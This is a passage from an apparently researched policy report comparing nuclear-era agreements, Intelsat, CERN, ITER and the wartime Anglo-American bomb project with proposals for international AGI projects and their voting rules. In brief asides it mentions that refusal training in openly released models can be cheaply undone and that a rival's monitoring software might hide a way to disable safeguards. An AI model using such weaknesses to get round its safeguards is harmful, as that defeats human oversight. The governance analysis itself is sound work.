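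The timing supports Gromyko's recollection, which isn't proof on its own. The first Soviet reactor started up only days before the commission's vote in December 1946. Soviet spies had also obtained a detailed description of the American bomb, so the secrets the United States was offering to share in stages were worth less to Stalin than Baruch supposed. Dropping the clause on the veto would have removed one Soviet objection, but not the objections to international ownership and foreign inspectors.

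A smaller agreement may have been possible. The day after Gromyko's 1947 offer, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He later wondered whether he had helped to waste an opportunity. He didn't think the United States or the Soviet Union would have renounced the bomb, but he thought that if talks on inspection had been well advanced when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, they might have led to a treaty that left two nuclear powers with small arsenals. He also admitted that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it.

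Twenty years later, the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which relied on inspections of nationally owned plants, much as the Soviet Union had proposed in 1947. By 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined, though other countries still had them. In 1948 Goldschmidt and his colleagues had called that sort of promise completely unrealistic. But the NPT let the superpowers keep their weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

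### Telling an enemy about locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. Early PALs were fairly simple devices, such as a switch that kept the arming circuit open until someone entered the right code. Later designs disable the weapon after several wrong attempts and sit deep inside it, so a thief can't easily bypass them.

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly because it kept weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them very lightly guarded. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs installed on weapons assigned to NATO. These locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a Soviet missile without orders, so the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union had them too.

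In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described American precautions, including locks on nuclear weapons, in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The administration wanted Soviet officials to take notice. McNaughton explained what the locks were for, but the United States kept secret their circuits, their codes and how they fitted into a warhead. The Soviet Union later built its own locks. It is hard to say how much the speech contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over their officers.

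In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve their precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would decide for itself which precautions to take, so neither had to reveal how they worked.

The United States was less forthcoming with China. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in PALs in the 1990s, but the American government decided not to share the technology. By then a PAL was much harder to separate from the weapon around it. Explaining how a modern PAL resists tampering might reveal how the warhead works, and a vague description would be of little use to people who already knew that such locks existed.

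*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises his argument, an interest in a rival's safety isn't enough when the technology is complex. Engineers from the two countries then have to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information and so requires a good deal of trust. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, which may be why the United States helped the Soviet Union at a time of great hostility but refused to help China three decades later.

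The recipient has to trust the sender as well. A lock made by another country might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. After 2001, Pakistan accepted American help guarding its nuclear arsenal but was reportedly wary of American locks for this reason, though the two countries were formally allies. An AI company might have the same worry about monitoring software written by a competitor. Telling a rival how to build its own safeguard avoids this problem, but the sender then can't be sure the rival has built it properly.

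### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976, the two countries signed a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The United States had not ratified either treaty by the mid-1980s, and President Ronald Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

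The dispute was partly about geology. Seismologists can estimate the size of a distant explosion from the waves it sends through the Earth, but the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries those waves better than the rock beneath Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests could therefore make a Soviet test seem about three times as powerful as it was. American analysts knew about the problem but disagreed on how much to correct for it. To settle the question, they needed to measure a Soviet explosion up close and compare the result with the seismic signal.

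The Reagan administration wanted to measure the power of explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it is getting shorter. The distance that a shock of a given strength travels through the rock grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so it doubles if the explosion is eight times as powerful. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements, which didn't require foreigners to be near their weapons.

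The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan for a Soviet one on 14 September. At each site the visitors installed their own cables and equipment, while seismic stations recorded the explosion from further away. The host still had to protect the design of its bomb, because a cable so close to the explosion might pick up other signals from the weapon. Rules the two countries later adopted let the host add a device that blocked those signals but let through the shock wave measurements.

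The experiment showed that each side could measure the other's tests without learning how to copy its weapons. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for both treaties. Each country could use cables to measure any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors to collect rock samples for those above 35 kilotons. The US Senate then approved the treaties, and they took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after the first was signed.

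By then the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion. The experiment may have mattered more for the contacts it created. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to protect Russian plutonium and uranium from theft, and some of the people involved had met through the 1988 tests. This fits Ding's argument that complex safety work depends on technical cooperation that builds trust.

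Politics also helped, as Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles in December 1987, and Gorbachev was willing to accept much more inspection than earlier Soviet leaders had been. But verification can stop when relations get worse. Russia halted American inspections under the New START arms treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

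### What made sharing possible

In the successful exchanges, states could share safety technology without giving up military advantage. McNaughton could recommend locks without explaining an American warhead, and a cable could measure the power of a Soviet bomb without revealing its design. This was not possible under Baruch's proposal, because the Authority needed the same plants and knowledge that gave the United States its lead.

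Going first was also easier when it carried little risk. The United States risked little by describing PALs, so it didn't need anything in return. The Joint Verification Experiment required giving up more secrecy, but the visits were reciprocal and only four weeks apart. If the Soviet Union had cancelled the second test, the United States would have lost some secrecy but no weapons. In 1946, going first could have meant the United States giving up the bomb, or the Soviet Union giving up the secrecy that protected it from the bomb.

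Rough equality helped with the test treaties because the same rules burdened both sides about equally. It doesn't seem necessary for every exchange, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962. But it probably matters more as cooperation gets deeper. A country that is behind will suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it there, and a country that is ahead will see equal sharing as a loss.

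The cases are few, and most involve the same two countries. They are better evidence that rivals can share safety methods and measurements than that they can develop AGI together. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 resembled the Joint Verification Experiment because each company examined something its rival had built without learning how to build it. The Baruch Plan is the closer precedent for a project that would take over its members' most advanced work.

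### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

In 1946 the American government owned the plants that made material for bombs, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies now build most frontier AI, and a government that wanted to put their models under international control would first have to buy out the companies or force them to comply. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary compute for a government project, which would amount to banning large training runs elsewhere. She adds that people dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

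Commercial secrets can also prevent inspection. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no routine inspections, and its system for monitoring compliance did not reveal a large Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with the treaty because it was concerned about proprietary information. AI developers have at least as much proprietary information to protect, and their competitors include companies in the same country.

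Unlike a country that hands over plutonium, a company that hands over its model's weights can keep a perfect copy, and it could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy. Goldschmidt thinks the United States had so few bombs in the late 1940s that it could not have hidden a significant number, whereas by 1986 the superpowers had so many that nobody could have checked a promise to destroy them all. With AI, one hidden copy might be enough to restart a programme if its owner also had the chips to run it.

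Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of a physical object, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Even the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. In a study that Hatz cites, the philosopher Toby Ord uses this spying to argue that a leading AI project could not expect to stay far ahead of its rivals. If he is right, a developer can't leave its safety work until just before it builds AGI, because its lead would give it too little time.

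Chips are a closer equivalent of uranium than weights are, but they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does nothing about weights that somebody has already released. Chips also have far more harmless uses than uranium did. In 1946 uranium had only limited commercial uses, so the Authority could have bought up the supply without disrupting much of the economy. An authority that owned all advanced chips would control the computing behind a large part of modern business and science.

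AI is also much harder to divide into safe and dangerous activities than atomic energy was. Barnard and colleagues could rely on the physical fact that no chain reaction could start without uranium. They also classed some power reactors as safe because these would burn "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without first separating it in a complex plant. They thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. Even this distinction was less firm than it looked, and within three months Baruch was warning that the public had overestimated the protection denaturing gave.

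AI has no material that only dangerous projects need. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to break into computers, and one model may be able to do both. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a little like denaturing, but if the model's weights are public, users can often undo that training cheaply and without a special plant. Developers may also discover a model's dangerous abilities only after they have trained it. An authority could limit compute instead, but as methods improved, people would be able to build dangerous systems within the limit.

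Governments in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. They agreed that it was dangerous, though they disagreed about who should control it. Governments today disagree about whether AI is dangerous, as Trump's talk of a hoax showed.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also thinks the plans of 1946 make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously today. The United States offered to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, though only under conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept.

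## How did governments divide votes, costs and ownership in projects they built together?

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, gave the most votes to the countries that expected to use its network most, and those countries also paid the most. CERN gives every member one vote, and the ITER fusion project requires unanimity for its biggest decisions. Britain had much weaker guarantees when it joined the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain about a year after the first successful test.

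### Why the United States wanted partners in space

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill explain why it didn't in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also appeal to poorer countries. Imposing a network on other countries would have made worse propaganda, and the United States would still have needed them to allow ground stations on their territory.

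The likely alternative was a private network owned by AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and require expensive ground equipment to track them. Most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else. American officials preferred geostationary satellites, which orbit at about 36,000 km and stay above the same point on the equator. Three can cover most of the world, and their ground stations are simpler.

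In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to build a network with other countries. Comsat was a private company, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. American officials first imagined a separate deal with each country, according to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025), a history by a former Intelsat official. European governments instead bargained as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

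The United States kept developing countries out of the talks because it expected them to demand one vote each, and it brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans. Putting off the hardest arguments helped the negotiators finish two years after Congress acted. They signed interim agreements in August 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later.

### The American majority

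Under the interim agreements, a member's quota determined how much it paid, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had. Negotiators set the quotas using estimates of international telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. The United States therefore owed $122 million of the first $200 million, and the Vatican owed $100,000.

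Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%, so Comsat, which cast the American votes, would always have a majority.

A simple majority was enough for routine business. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the United States also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes in total, so at least four votes had to come from Europe. Britain alone could supply these, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. But for certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes after 60 days of argument. The Europeans could then delay the United States but not stop it, as long as Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it.

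Comsat also managed the whole system, so the largest owner chose the contractors and ran the satellites. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, later told an interviewer for COMSAT History that early Intelsat was "very much a creature of the United States."

An early dispute shows how the rules worked in practice. NASA wanted a satellite quickly to communicate with ships that supported its crewed flights, and offered to pay for the service. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. After what Pelton recalls as a heated argument, the committee agreed to build NASA's satellite first. The Americans had to persuade some of the others to get this decision.

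The agreements also divided the work and the knowledge that came out of it. Comsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and it had to spread contracts among members according to their quotas only when bids were about equal. This favoured American companies at first, because they were ahead. Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. The rule excluded rocket inventions, which could also have helped a country build missiles.

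### How the other members cut American control

The Europeans accepted American control under the interim agreements in exchange for negotiating permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms by then. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, and was willing to have less influence afterwards. Talks on the permanent agreements began in February 1969 and took more than two years, but the United States lost nothing by the delay because the interim agreements stayed in force until members replaced them.

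The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973. Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the business, still depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any votes above that limit went in equal shares to the other governors.

The Board could pass an important proposal if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States no longer had a majority or an automatic veto. It could block the first route by itself, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second.

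The treaty also created an Assembly in which each country had one vote. The Assembly dealt with general policy and amendments, while the Board kept control of budgets and satellites. Comsat's role as manager ended in 1979, when Intelsat's own staff took over. The American share kept falling as other countries made more calls. It was about 22% by 1999, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* (2005).

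### Soviet competition and what members gained

The Soviet Union proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971. It gave every member one vote, which looked fairer than Intelsat's system, but it remained small. Soviet satellite technology was behind, and most long-distance Soviet calls were domestic. Countries that wanted to reach the rest of the world had more to gain from Intelsat, even with a small vote there.

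Intelsat also faced little competition in the West, because for years only the United States could launch Western communications satellites, and it refused to launch Intelsat's commercial rivals. France and West Germany got an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974 only after agreeing not to use it commercially. That helped persuade Intelsat's European partners to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979, so that they could stop depending on the United States for launches.

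Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their investment, access to the technology and the right to own their ground stations. The system covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Pelton reports that its annual charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s, although general prices more than doubled. Better technology would probably have made calls cheaper under AT&T too. Many callers received little of the saving, because the national telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat kept their own prices high.

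Hadshar and MacAskill also credit Intelsat with spreading American influence in developing countries. This is harder to judge, since American films and television would have spread anyway. Countries kept joining Intelsat, which had more than 140 members by the end of the 1990s, and this is stronger evidence that the arrangement suited them.

### Privatisation

A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly first, to avoid doing Intelsat "significant economic harm", but the Assembly could only make recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed competing systems. In January 1985 every member except the United States backed a resolution urging countries not to take part in competing systems between America and Europe. According to Katkin, the American regulator authorised such a system soon afterwards. PanAmSat, an American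 company, launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic.

The new companies complained that Intelsat paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits. Many of its owners were also the national authorities that decided whether a competitor could enter their market. Hecker, testifying for Congress's auditors in *Telecommunications* (2005), said that some owners had also come to dislike the arrangement because governments took too long to make business decisions. Intelsat had to charge the same rates everywhere, so competition on the busy routes forced it to cut prices on every route. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American government's original reason for supporting Intelsat.

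In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in Bermuda, and each owner received shares in proportion to its investment. The members could divide Intelsat fairly easily because they had agreed all along on who owned what. Four private investors bought the company in 2005 for about $5 billion. A small treaty organisation, now known as ITSO, remains to make sure the company keeps serving poorer countries, and it is reviewing how to secure its own minimum funding (ITSO, 2026).

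### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat shows that a leading country can give its allies real influence without giving up control. They don't argue that a joint AGI project would be a good idea, and they list four ways AGI differs from satellites.

AGI might be worth far more than these projects. That could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be valuable, but it also makes it more tempting for the leader to keep everything. Hadshar and MacAskill add that the members would need to share the gains with outsiders.

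AGI would also matter more to armed forces than Intelsat's satellites did. Intelsat could avoid much of this problem because countries launched separate military satellites, but military and civilian AI are harder to separate. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving only founding members full access to the technology. Either option would make secrets easier to protect but do little to ease a race with China.

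Governments are less involved in AI than they were in satellites. By 1964 the American government had paid for much of the satellite research and controlled all the launches, so it was offering to share something it already controlled, as it had with its atomic plants in 1946.

The last difference is that the United States depends more on its allies. It needs advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which in turn needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, though it might also make negotiations take longer. Hadshar and MacAskill note that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or had enough chips to develop AGI. Allies would then have to rely on the terms they had already secured.

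The interim agreements might also be hard to copy. The United States accepted a later renegotiation because it expected its lead to shrink. A country that expected AI to speed up its own AI research might think its lead would grow, which would give it less reason to promise its partners more votes later.

### Equal votes at CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Each member contributes according to its national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote on the governing council, like every other member. Each country sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists, and the council decides most questions by simple majority.

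CERN's founding convention states that the organization shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Early plans for a European laboratory had included a nuclear reactor, but the founders left it out, partly because reactors had military and commercial uses. Excluding work they would have wanted to keep to themselves made it easier to share everything else.

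Some of CERN's work turned out to be commercially valuable. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software for free. Members accepted this partly because they had joined to do physics and had not planned to sell anything.

Members can leave by giving notice, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. The laboratory has lasted through wars and political crises, but Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the council suspended Russia's observer status in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

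Several plans for European AI projects use CERN's name. But an AI laboratory that published everything would give its most dangerous results to everyone, and one that kept them secret would lose much of what makes CERN easy to join. A safety laboratory would also need access to companies' models, the difficulty Ho and colleagues raised. CERN built its own accelerators, so it never needed a competitor's permission to use them.

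### Rivals and spare parts at ITER

At a summit in Geneva in November 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan called for international work on fusion, the process that powers the sun. The result was ITER, an experimental reactor now under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. They signed the current agreement in 2006.

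The EU pays five-elevenths of ITER's construction cost because it hosts the project, and the other six members pay one-eleventh each. Members provide most of this as finished parts. When they can't reach consensus, their votes are weighted by contribution, but they must agree unanimously on matters such as the overall budget. Each member can use the project's inventions without charge in its publicly funded fusion research, and all have promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes.

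Contributing parts lets each government spend its money at home and gives its companies experience with a new technology. It is also an expensive way to build a reactor. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, though fewer factories would have been easier to manage. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. Engineers later found that the edges of some sections were the wrong shape to weld together, and repairs helped delay the project by years.

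In 2006 the members expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion to build and to start operating in 2016. The cost is now likely to exceed €20 billion, and under a 2024 plan research would begin in 2034. Sharing the work contributed to these problems because no single manager could simply move a contract from one member's factory to another's. Another cause is that nobody has built a machine like this before.

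The United States left ITER in 1999 over its cost and rejoined in 2003. The 2006 agreement made leaving harder. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, the EU can't withdraw as long as it is the host, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. Russia has kept delivering parts since 2022, even as its relations with most of the other members collapsed. A joint AGI project might want equally strict withdrawal rules but would have trouble accepting ITER's delays. Intelsat, which chose contractors mainly on price and quality, launched its first satellite within eight months of its founding.

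ITER shows that the United States, Russia and China can share an expensive and potentially valuable technology. It is much weaker evidence that they would share one that was close to working. Commercial fusion power was decades away when they agreed to share their inventions, so no member was giving up a product it could sell.

### How Britain lost its share in the bomb

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb. American officials suggested a joint project, but the British government was cautious about giving up its lead. By the end of 1942 the British wanted to join, but the United States was far ahead and had begun to restrict what it told them.

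Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain should receive after the war, because the United States was paying most of the cost.

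British scientists then moved to American laboratories and helped to design the bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was also passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In July 1945 the British representatives formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials couldn't find his copy of the agreement, and Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing secret nuclear information with any other country. The ban applied even to Britain, which had already given the United States its ideas and scientists and could not withdraw that contribution.

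Britain still had some bargaining power because it controlled part of the uranium supply from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 the United States offered a limited exchange of information in return for more of that uranium. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The exchange was disappointing, and Fuchs's arrest in 1950 made Americans even less willing to share.

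Britain regained access to American nuclear weapons information after showing that it could build the weapons without help. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957, which made Americans worry about their lead. The next year Congress changed the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and the American and British governments signed a new agreement that is still in force.

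The story is a warning to any junior partner in an AGI project. Roosevelt seems to have meant what he promised, but the promise was secret, had no force in American law and depended on two leaders who had left office by the time Congress acted. A treaty approved by Congress would have been harder to ignore, but it might still have failed, because Congress can override a treaty by passing a law, and by 1946 the United States needed little from Britain except uranium.

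### The four projects compared

| | Intelsat | CERN | ITER | Wartime bomb project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Commercial satellite network | Basic physics | Test fusion as a source of energy | Atomic bomb |
| **Voting** | By use; American majority until 1973, then a 40% cap | One vote per member | Unanimous on major decisions; otherwise by contribution | Joint committee, but Americans ran the work |
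| **Funding** | By share of use | By national income | Five-elevenths from the EU, the rest in equal shares; mostly parts | Mostly American |
| **Ownership of results** | Satellites owned in proportion to investment; inventions free for use in the network | Published or made generally available | Inventions shared for fusion research | No shared ownership; American president decided commercial terms |
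| **Military use** | Excluded from specialised services; members could run separate military satellites | None | None | The aim; use required both countries' consent |
| **Exit** | Three months' notice, plus a share of existing commitments | Written notice | After ten years, except for the host; construction share still due | No agreed terms |
| **Outcome** | Global coverage in 1969; privatised in 2001 | Major discoveries; still running | Unfinished, late and over budget | Bomb in 1945; sharing ended in 1946 and resumed in 1958 |

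Votes tended to be unequal when a project had commercial stakes. Intelsat's largest investors wanted control over their money, and smaller members accepted having fewer votes because they received a useful service and owned a definite share of the satellites. CERN could offer equal votes and open publication because its results had little immediate commercial or military value. ITER's members expected commercial value only in the distant future, so they shared inventions but competed over who would make the parts.

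Projects with military stakes tended to be secret and controlled by the leading partner. Intelsat's members shared satellite technology but not rockets, and kept their military satellites separate. Britain and the United States could not separate the military part of their project, because its purpose was to build an atomic bomb.

It is hard to tell from only four cases how much the voting rules mattered. A partner's continuing usefulness may have mattered more. Intelsat always needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic, whereas the United States could build bombs without British scientists once it knew how. An ally that gave an AGI project researchers or training data might, like Britain, no longer be needed once the model was trained, but one that supplied chips or electricity for running the model would be harder to drop.

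## Should one international project have a monopoly on building AGI?

Two proposals would give an international AI project the right to forbid outsiders from doing similar work, a right that CERN, ITER and Intelsat did not have. A monopoly might end the race between developers and leave more time for safety work, but it would concentrate enormous power in one organisation. The voting rules in the more detailed proposal could also let the United States make nearly every decision alone.

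### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because it might become dangerous during training. They want all advanced AI research to take place in one facility, whose staff would watch training constantly and stop it at the first signs of danger. It would be illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing anywhere else.

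They suggest limiting training runs to 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Governments would order cloud computing companies to refuse larger runs. They would also track advanced chips, and block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud.

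That limit is now very strict. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given model fell tenfold every two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in four years. Enforcement would get harder as the limit fell, because far more organisations can afford a small training run than a huge one.

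Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for ways to get the same abilities from designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. All member countries would share the first products, which would be narrow scientific tools, for example for medical research. General-purpose systems would come later.

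Even safety research could be dangerous to share. If researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone outside the facility could apply it to a large model and make that model much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting the facility's findings before sharing them with other scientists, including those from member countries.

Some proponents of a single project would build its facility without an internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and divide its scientists into separate groups. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But it is a poor precedent because it failed to keep out Soviet spies.

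MAGIC would be open to every country, and the United States and China could lead it. But only some members might take part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. The others would give up the right to build advanced AI and would have to trust the countries inside the facility.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to any of this, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and later combine them in a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, puts the ban first. His group's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban without proposing a joint project to build AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial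 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also halt dangerous development while letting people use existing, safe AI.

The reason to let one project build AGI, instead of banning everyone from building it, is that safety researchers may need advanced models to study. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that a complete shutdown can stop the research it is meant to allow time for. A monopoly would let that research continue in one place. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also worries that international limits of this kind tend to centralise AI development and concentrate power.

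### "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill sets out a project that he thinks the United States might be willing to join. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that are important to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Other countries could buy shares, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

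The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would begin by speeding up AI development, unlike MAGIC, which would begin by holding it back. MacAskill wants the project to have a large enough lead that, once AI can do AI research, it can pause for months at a time while researchers use AI to work on safety.

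If current trends continue, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. He therefore wants the project to start soon. The risk is that the project would bring AGI closer and then fail to use its lead to slow down.

MacAskill would ban less outside the project than Hausenloy and colleagues would. Under his draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that recursive self-improvement is the main danger, and that a ban on all large models would also stop useful ones, such as AI that forecasts events, advises on policy or helps governments find agreements. He wants governments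 to encourage these useful models with grants and prizes.

A narrower monopoly would be easier for companies to accept and would give other countries less reason to build their own AI industries. But inspectors would have to judge what a model could do, not just how much computing went into it. MacAskill replies that so few companies can afford such training runs that the project could audit each one repeatedly and place supervisors inside the companies. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance.

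That comparison may be too optimistic. A company knows when it is falsifying its accounts, but a developer that trains a model to write software may also be making it better at AI research without intending to. Amodei says AI is advancing faster mainly because it helps to build its successors. If so, the rule might forbid some of the industry's most profitable products. MacAskill also warns that someone could give a permitted model forbidden abilities by training it further.

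### Who could block what?

Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept the ban and did not attack members. New members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Under the draft treaty, most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include which developer to hire, when to release a model, how to limit the values and rules it follows, who may join, which countries are in good standing and whether to change the treaty.

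With 52% of the votes, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points for a major decision. Its share of the votes would rise if companies bought some of the 23%, because companies would get no votes with their shares. It would rise further if the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes, which the draft leaves unclear. The project's board would include only countries that had made more than 1% of the investment.

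| Who has votes | American share of votes | More needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder is a country, and all can vote | 52% | 14.7 points |
| The founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| The founders and countries in good standing; companies buy the 23% | 67.5% | None |
| The founders only | 77.6% | None |

Under the treaty text, the United States could therefore make major decisions alone unless other countries held more than 26% of the project in voting shares. The other founders have only 15%. To make up the difference, foreign governments would have to buy a little over 1% of the project if the shares for countries in good standing carried votes, and more than 11% if they didn't.

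At the start, when few new members had bought shares, the United States could use its two-thirds of the votes to change the treaty or to keep out countries whose votes would limit its power.

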